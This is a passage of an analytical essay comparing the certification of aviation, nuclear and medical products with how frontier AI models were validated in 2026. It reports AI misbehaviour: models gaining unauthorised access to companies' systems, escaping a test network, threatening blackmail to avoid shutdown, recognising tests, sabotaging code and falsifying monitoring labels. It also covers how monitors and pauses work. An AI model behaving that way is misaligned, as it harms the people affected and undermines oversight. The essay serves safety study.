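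| System | Task | Source of correct answers | If the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Detect one eye disease | Specialists' grading of images | A specialist examines positives; negatives return in a year |
| Collins cruise level | Recommend an altitude | The algorithm it replaces | The pilot can ignore the advice |
| Collision-avoidance network | Reproduce a table of advice | The table | Stored corrections override the network |

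All three use a frozen model, so people use the same version that developers tested. A frontier AI developer could also freeze its model, at least for long enough to carry out one important task. Keeping the task narrow is harder, since developers would want a powerful AI for problems that they can't break into small, familiar pieces.

Of these features, immediate access to correct answers probably does the most to shorten calendar time, because it lets developers run thousands of tests in parallel.

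The fallbacks also let regulators accept systems that make mistakes. IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients who had the disease, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, so another test a year later gives many of them another chance to be diagnosed. The FDA might have demanded a much higher sensitivity, and therefore a larger trial, if a missed case had meant immediate blindness.

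## How frontier AI models are checked before use in 2026

A regulator decided how well the eye test and the cruise-level network had to perform their single tasks, but the developer of a frontier model usually sets the standard itself. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and has the company assess the severe risks from its own models and choose how to reduce them. Developers also invite outside evaluators, who can criticise a model or its safeguards but can't withhold certification.

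### Release intervals

New models come out faster than outsiders can review the old ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) finished writing the questions for a new test on 26 July and published the results in *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November. In those 17 weeks, OpenAI released six of the 18 models in their main comparison, and Google and Anthropic released five each. That is nearly one a week in total, or about one every three weeks from each company. Many were smaller or lightly updated versions, but each had changed, so evidence about the previous model applied less well.

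A finding about a model can change quickly. In mid-August, OpenAI thought that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it announced that Astra did reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about eleven weeks after the announcement.

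### What outside evaluators get to see

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. To get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, METR (2026) ran it through an API, the kind of connection customers' software uses, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR couldn't establish the bound without more hard tasks. This is less reassuring than a wing surviving the largest load engineers can apply, because it leaves open how dangerous the model's capabilities might be.

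METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its evidence included the 38 tasks, the trend from earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Some evaluators get more time and access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and had a one-month assessment window. Later in the year, METR saw a lot of non-public data while assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

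In November OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees and a procedure for settling disputes. The pilot is roughly the reverse of the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, in which Boeing's own staff make findings for the regulator.

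Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident during its cyber tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic had already found similar problems in its own evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

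Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not find the fourth case, which happened in January, until August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as bad. Few certified industries could check records on that scale in weeks, and this review is probably the best example of AI shortening its own validation. But the fourth case went unnoticed for seven months because nobody had looked in the right place, and Boeing's simulator sessions missed the danger of MCAS for much the same reason.

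### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public argument about whether a frontier model is safe enough to use is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it calls Model 2. One part concerns misalignment, and Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from it was low. Its argument is built much like a safety case, and these are its main claims:

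- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they are hiding.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
- Unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations should also do little harm.
- If a model is misaligned in a known or situation-dependent way, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe. If the misalignment is unknown and affects everything, they are "somewhat likely" to.

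Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Its use of experience with earlier models resembles the way aviation regulators rely on older aircraft. But Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

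Three METR researchers examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

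Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote, but it redacted nothing and they kept their conclusions. The review appeared 14 weeks after the date the report covers. By late November, Anthropic had released the five newer Claude models in Kelly and colleagues' comparison.

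METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In another review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident.

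METR was right to use this operating history, but it became available only after the decision it was supposed to inform. The FAA also approved the Boeing 777 before the aircraft had built up operating experience, but only after a test programme designed to substitute for that experience.

A company can also carry on after an outsider finds its case inadequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei said the change was needed for flexibility, and pointed to costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos. An aircraft manufacturer lacks that flexibility because it can't deliver airliners until the regulator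 is satisfied.

### When limited capability stops being an argument

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is reasonable for a model that can't do catastrophic damage, since such a model's goals don't matter much. The reason doesn't apply to the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind, because an AI that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could also do enormous harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 2% chance of being secretly misaligned in everything it does, and that safeguards would then have a 40% chance of failing to stop it. If the model has only a 1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 2% × 40% × 1%, or 1 in 12,500. If it is certainly capable, the risk rises to 1 in 125, even with the same alignment and safeguards. To get back to 1 in 12,500, the developer would have to reduce the product of the other two probabilities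 a hundredfold, and METR found those parts of the argument the least convincing.

The capability argument weakens before that point too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. The threshold is meant to give notice before the danger arrives, so crossing it is consistent with low risk, but would suggest that the developer has less time to find another argument. A METR update two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tests on Mythos 5 had the same problem. A developer can argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous only while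 the tests are hard enough to find the model's limits.

### OpenAI's stages and its two pauses

OpenAI begins checking a model before it is finished. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The fullest account of the document from outside the company is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

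| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages, OpenAI's source code | Alignment, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Use by the public | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, automatic filters, investigation afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation at the first stage because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before employees use a model for ordinary work, staff test its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding sessions. The most capable models also go to outside testers before public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

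The stages resemble the NRC's construction permit and operating licence, except that a model can already do harm at the first stage. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was the main cause of the July escape from OpenAI's testing environment, which reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A check just before release would have happened too late or not at all.

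OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its newest model for two weeks. Under the timetable it set for future alarms, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the work immediately if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune, 2026).

The first public test of this came on 20 September. An agent in training, working on a search task, exploited a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, well within the target. But staff didn't stop the job for two and a half hours, which appears to be far longer than the August procedure allowed.

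OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October, while it investigated the cause and blocked the route in two independent layers. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months, but they were also reconsidering how pilots would respond and how the FAA should check such systems, whereas OpenAI mainly had one specific hole to close. The pause is good evidence that a leading company will stop work after a warning, but it gives little indication of how long a thorough revalidation would take.

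OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That doesn't include the time people need to decide, which probably took the longest in September. The company also has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to break out of the isolated environment. This is a sensible use of AI labour, but it is reassuring only if the models try as hard as they can.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its current proposals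 are initial guidelines, and some critics doubt that safety cases suit AI at all.

### Humanity's First Exam

These reviews mostly check whether a model might do something terrible. Ordinary reliability is easier to measure. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, tried to measure basic reliability with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four, which vary the names, layout or details but keep the task equally hard.

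Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated two scores from those answers. The first is the chance that a single answer is right. The second is much stricter because a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
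| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strict measure, which requires all 16 tries at a question to be correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time. It does better because it answers most questions correctly every time and a few wrongly almost every time, so a developer learns very little by asking it the same question again.

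Among the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family of four. When one of these models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one. A model's success on three versions of a simple task is therefore only limited evidence that it will succeed on the fourth, so developers can't infer results between tested cases as wing engineers do.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong, but models rarely got the other three versions wrong. This supports the concern about using one AI model to check another.

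### Comparing the exam with certified products

These scores look very poor beside the standards in earlier sections. GPT-6.2 Astra gets about one answer in 45 wrong. The owner of the reactor shutdown software wanted fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, and catastrophic failures of an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

However, dividing one of these numbers by another would be a mistake because an answer, a demand and a flight hour are different units. A flight computer may respond to 36,000 inputs in an hour. The consequences of failure differ even more. Miscounting mugs is usually harmless, whereas the aviation figure counts only failures that could destroy the aircraft. It excludes the more frequent failures of single parts that have backups. The exam gave models no tools and no second chance, so it measured something closer to a single component than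 to a complete system. A second chance also made IDx-DR's missed cases easier for the FDA to accept.

The questions are also unrepresentative, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model from a panel of mostly older models had got wrong. The exam therefore probably exaggerates how often a model fails at simple tasks in everyday use. On the 136 original questions, the volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, a lower score than the best models got on the whole exam.

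Even a perfect score on the exam would fall short of what the owner of the reactor software needed, which was 4,602 successes in a row. The exam collects 3,264 answers from each model. If all were correct and independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than once in about 1,090 tries on similar questions. Since repeating a question adds so little, it may be fairer to count just the 544 distinct questions, which would show only that the model fails less than once in about 180 tries.

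## What AI lacks that certified products have, and what it has that they lack

Certified products are easier to judge than frontier AI because they have more stable designs, better physical models and longer operating histories. Other differences between them may matter more.

| Feature | Airliners | Flight software | Reactors | Medical devices | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Mostly small changes | Developers trace each change | Slow to change | Small changes that add up | New models every few weeks |
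| Way to predict untested cases | Equations for structures | Very little | Codes checked on scale models | Machines that imitate wear | Formulas for average error only |
| Operating history | Millions of flights by similar aircraft | Long, for related programs | Long for parts, short for new designs | Trials, then registries | Vast, but for ordinary tasks |
| What engineers see inside | Parts they understand | Code they can read | Parts they understand | The device, but less of the body's response | Every number, but few of the meanings |
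| Can it recognise a test? | No | Only if someone programs it to | No | No | Sometimes |
| Cost of another trial | High | Low | Very high | High | Low |

### Whether a record survives retraining

A developer can freeze a model so that every copy has exactly the same weights, while no aircraft manufacturer can make its planes that nearly identical. Updates are harder to validate for a model, however. When Boeing changes a wingtip, the fuel pumps stay the same, so engineers can keep most of the earlier certification evidence. Retraining a model doesn't confine the changes to one part in this way, so earlier test results may not hold for the new version.

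Two models can also have similar histories and still differ in important ways. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how a developer wants its AI to behave, then gave them alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. A reviewer who compared only the alignment training might have called the models substantially equivalent, as the FDA does with hip implants.

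Some good behaviour does last through later training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught a small Claude model about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and the improvement lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning also aimed at harmless behaviour, so it was a fairly easy test. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

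Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every significant update. The developer would run the same statistical tests on the new model, which could be quick because the tests are automatic and don't require access to the model's internals. The new certificate would not rely on the old model's record. That is probably the right approach for a retrained model, although new abilities would need new tests, as with the FDA's advance plans for updates.

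### Predicting behaviour in new situations

AI does have something resembling physical laws in scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs. They predict how much a model's average error at guessing the next word will fall as developers add data and computing power. But an average over billions of words is almost no help in predicting whether a model would blackmail someone.

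The science underlying traditional safety engineering is the study of how faults cause failures, which engineers set out in diagrams such as fault trees. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) knew of no proposed equivalent for frontier AI. They suggested, mainly to start a discussion, that it might consist of evaluating a model's capabilities and improving the model in response. This would show how the model behaved in the tests but not why, so it would be a poor basis for predicting how the model would behave elsewhere.

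The blackmail example comes from experiments Anthropic reported in 2025, in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learned that the employee about to shut it down was having an affair, and it could threaten to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 did this largely because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for a model that was using tools and acting by itself.

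The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests. This cut its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger set. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and mostly made the tests less informative.

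The researchers then wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These were much less like the tests, since the AI itself was not tempted to do anything. A set of these conversations 1/28 the size of the larger set lowered the rate just as much, and the resulting model also did better in an audit.

The difference showed up in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the blackmail tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Those tests did not show that, in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

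These results are encouraging because they show alignment training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but they can't yet substitute for a physical model. Wing engineers calculate the breaking load before the test, whereas Kutasov and colleagues had to train each model to find out how it would behave. Leaving out one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%. The researchers also say they can't fully explain why some of their methods work and can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm.

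More recent work at Anthropic has not solved the problem. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### What AI assurance is missing

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who both have long experience with critical systems, explain why AI is so hard to assure. They divide safety engineering into eight steps. The first five describe the system's surroundings, what it should do, what could go wrong, the requirements that would make it safe, and whether those requirements cover every hazard. The sixth specifies how the system will work, the seventh verifies it, and the eighth presents the overall case.

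The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, and so can't properly do the first five steps. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, which makes the sixth and seventh difficult. Developers therefore fall back on methods such as random tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods deliver "very low confidence".

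They argue that the field lacks theories connecting what testers measure with what they need to know. Flight software has some such theories. For example, when a developer reports that its MC/DC tests found no errors, a reviewer can use the theory behind those tests to conclude that the program has no unreachable code. But reviewers don't yet have a theory for inferring, from a report that an AI model refused 10,000 harmful requests, how it would respond to a new kind of request.

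Bloomfield and Rushby argue that more effort with the same methods won't close the gap, because critical systems need different methods from everyday ones. They recommend simple monitors like those that aviation engineers put around neural networks. Operators can keep a reactor core safe by watching a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without following everything that happens inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby complained that the AI safety frameworks they had read left out such protection and relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. That criticism is partly out of date, since OpenAI now isolates and monitors its models during research, but monitors still work only where danger is easy to recognise.

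They also consider a safety argument based on design stronger than one based on probability. A civil reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material, so nobody has to calculate how unlikely such an explosion is. An AI developer can make a similar argument if a model has no connection to dangerous equipment, but not if the model's task requires that connection.

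### A billion users

More than a billion people use AI, so developers collect operating history much faster than any airline. If each user made one request a day, a fault that affected one request in a billion would occur about once a day, though somebody would still have to notice it. Even an industry as large as aviation has to wait years for faults that rare to appear.

Nearly all of this history concerns ordinary tasks, such as writing code or answering questions. It is good evidence that those tasks will go much the same next month as they did last month, but weak evidence about a single action that nobody has taken before. Claude's record in chat was similarly weak evidence about how it would behave with tools.

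McDermid and colleagues use a humanoid robot to illustrate the general problem. In a care home, the main danger is that it will hurt a frail person who moves unexpectedly, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory, it is more likely to hurt a maintenance worker, who needs a way to switch off its autonomy before going near it. Ten years of safe factory work would provide little evidence of how gently the robot can lift someone out of bed.

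Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the format of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A model's record of refusals may therefore depend partly on how users formatted their prompts.

### Models that notice tests

Evidence from testing is useful only if a product behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Software, unlike a wing, can detect a test and behave differently during it. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars used their full pollution controls during the test but not on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this. Researchers found the excess emissions by attaching measuring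 equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of AI tests and many tests are obviously artificial. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during alignment tests that it seemed to be being tested. It also misbehaved more often when they suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind lists this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* among the cases that influenced his team's change of direction.

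A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for finding such suspicions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working. One language model turns the activations into a written description, and a second tries to recreate the activations from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations.

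The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the tool detected signs of test awareness more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The tool gave the same signal about 4% of the time in ordinary use, presumably mostly by mistake, so a result barely above 5% means little. But the signal is more credible because it changed as the researchers expected when they made the tests more realistic.

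A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulation. If it behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, it may then do serious damage. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems, an evaluation partner had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

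Developers can respond as the Volkswagen researchers did, by watching models in real use or building tests from real records. Reading a model's written reasoning also helps, but is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

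### Adversaries

Some critics of safety cases for AI object that safety engineering methods suit complicated machines whose many parts engineers understand, and where the main task is to keep accidental failures rare. An AI system may instead be a fairly simple arrangement around one part that nobody understands. The danger may also come from an adversary, either a person misusing the model or the model itself.

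Methods designed for random failures don't handle adversaries well. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in response to one prompt in a billion. Three million random tests would have a 99.7% chance of missing that prompt, and ordinary users would rarely type it. An attacker who found it could use it every time. A secretly hostile model could also behave well until it reached the one situation in which it expected to succeed. Backups provide less protection than they do for pumps, because two copies of a model might conspire to fail together.

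Levy and Perl accept this limit. They treat failures as natural and random, as aviation does, and their statistical certificate covers neither deliberate attacks nor situations unlike those the developer sampled.

There is already some evidence of hostile models. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. Falsifying labels is especially troubling for validation because it damages the evidence as well as the product.

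Certified industries do have some experience with attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe design basis threats, the attacks that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand. An AI developer could likewise assume that its model is hostile and show that the safeguards would stop it anyway. To show this, the developer needs a team that tries hard to beat the safeguards, and a failure rate from random tests can't replace that team's work. The developer could instead show that the model isn't hostile, and ordinary methods would then again cover much of the remaining risk. But METR's reviewers found Anthropic's argument that its model isn't hostile among the least convincing parts of its case.

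### Copies, repeated trials and inspection

AI developers also have an advantage over Boeing and Westinghouse, because they can make as many exact copies of a model as they have computers to run. Two aircraft of the same type differ slightly in manufacture and maintenance, whereas a fault in one copy of a model is certain to be in all of them. This makes testing more efficient, but it also means a fault can affect every copy in service at once.

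Developers can also repeat a trial exactly. A test pilot who has met a false sensor reading in the simulator will probably recognise the next one, but a model can start each trial with no memory of the last. This lets researchers change one detail and see its effect. When Kutasov and colleagues changed only the name of the AI in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under names other than Claude. They took this to suggest that the model's safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude.

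Investigators can also inspect everything inside a model. When Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to trace the problem to faulty training data. Understanding a whole model is much harder. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, towards research that could help safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. For now, inspection provides useful clues but doesn't let investigators calculate what a model will do.

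AI can also do much of the checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and used the results to improve it. The best methods also worked in separate audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

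The agents could readily tell whether they had succeeded, because all ten problems already had public tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research in general is enormously difficult. Where no test exists, people have to judge the agents' work, and they may not notice its mistakes. AI labour will therefore probably shorten the parts of validation that people already know how to do, and help less with the rest.

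### How many trials a failure rate requires

Cheap copies make it possible to demonstrate failure rates that are out of reach for most physical products. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

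(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trial lasts an hour and 10,000 copies of the AI run at once, the trials take 300 hours, or less than two weeks. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes three billion trials, which would take the same 10,000 copies about 34 years. With Butler and Finelli's limit of ten copies, it would take about 34,000 years. Ten million copies would finish in 300 hours, but the computing would cost the same. At a made-up price of $10 an hour, the one-in-a-million test would cost $30 million and the one-in-a-billion test $30 billion.

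Levy and Perl propose a statistical shortcut for estimating how often a network will fail, even if it never fails in the sample. They make small random changes to an input, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time, and fit a bell curve to those scores to calculate the failure rate. In one check involving random typing errors, the estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true success rates, which were about 94%. That error is small enough for a system that fails 6% of the time, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

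The simple calculation also assumes, among other things, that the trials are independent. As with the repeated questions in Humanity's First Exam, three million minor variations on 1,000 scenarios might provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials, which could show only that the failure rate is below about one in 330. A developer can reduce this problem by writing more varied scenarios, but it is difficult to check that they are varied enough.

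The model must also stay the same. Freezing the weights is enough for a quick action, but during an action lasting months, the model would build up notes and instructions that weren't in any one-hour trial. Longer trials would fix this, but if each lasted a month, the one-in-a-million test would take 25 years with 10,000 copies of the model.

Testers also have to recognise failures. If they noticed only half of them, three million apparent successes would show that the failure rate is below two in a million instead of one in a million. This error is small compared with the others if testers miss failures at random, but it could be far larger if the model hides the worst ones.

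Finally, the test tasks have to resemble the real one, and this is the assumption most likely to fail for an action without precedent. Running more copies of the model doesn't help, because there are no past cases to sample fairly, and a model that recognises a simulation may not act as it would in reality.

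## How long AI validation might take, and what the comparison is worth

The table below divides the times from the earlier cases into time spent on evidence that takes a fixed time to collect, on review and similar labour, and on rework.

| Case | Total time | Fixed-time evidence | Review and other labour | Rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 7 | 8 years 4 months from first flight | 686 flight hours, about 4 weeks | About 1 year of ordinary testing, then 2 to 3 years of safety assessments | 20 months grounded, then about 3 years on the anti-ice system |
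| 777-9 | Almost 13 years, unfinished | 4,800 flight hours by July 2026, about 200 days | Not separable | Much of the nearly 7 years since first flight |
| AP1000 | 3 years 10 months | Little, as it reused AP600 tests | 27 months of staff review, 19 of other steps | A later amendment took 4 years 7 months |
| NuScale US600 | 6 years | Valve tests, length unknown | 41 months of staff review, 31 of other steps | Valve and boron changes, during the review |
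| U.S. EPR | 7 years 2 months, then suspended | Unknown | 84 months of staff review | Repeated revisions, during the review |
| Kemmerer permit | 1 year 11 months | None on a full-size plant | Nearly all of it | Not separable |
| Sapien valve | Almost 4.5 years | 12 months of follow-up | 41 months of enrolment, analysis and review | Unknown |
| IDx-DR | At most 16 months | Almost none | About 6 months of enrolment, 3 of review | None during the trial |
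| Recent 510(k) devices | 144 days on average | Often none | 75 days at the FDA | Part of the 69 days companies spent answering |

The division is rough because the parts overlap. Flight software is missing because there is little evidence on how long approval under DO-178C takes.

Evidence that takes a fixed time to gather accounts for a small part of most of these totals. Its share is largest for the Sapien valve, where the year of follow-up took a little under a quarter of the time. Review accounts for most of the reactor times, and rework for much of the aircraft times. A forecaster who applied the MAX 7's eight years to an AI model would therefore be assuming, among other things, that the model had a fault as slow to fix as the one in the aircraft's anti-ice system.

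Counting only finished approvals would make the times look shorter. The NRC certified four of the six new reactor designs discussed earlier, after a median of 81 months. If the two suspended designs count as slower than all the others, the median rises to about 100 months.

### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a developer has a finished model and wants to trust it with one irreversible task that lasts a month. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

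- The developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, which takes about 3,000 successful trials. With 3,000 copies running at once, the trials take a month, as long as the task itself.
- The safety case contains 30 separate arguments, and each takes four person-months to review. Twenty full-time reviewers finish in six months.
- Each serious fault takes two months to fix, one month of new trials and two months to review the change.
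- These steps follow one another.
- AI can do three-quarters of the reviewing and fixing ten times faster than people. People do the rest at their usual speed.

Only the figure of four person-months comes from a real case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They had little contact with the company, and they looked for problems without fixing them.

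| Situation | People only | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| No serious faults | 7 months | 3 months |
| Three serious faults | 22 months | 10 months |
| Ten serious faults | 57 months | 26 months |
| Three serious faults, and each trial lasts a year | 66 months | 54 months |

With three faults, the developer runs the trials four times, which takes four months. Reviewing and fixing take another 18 months. AI help cuts the 18 months to

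18 × (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/10) ≈ 5.9 months

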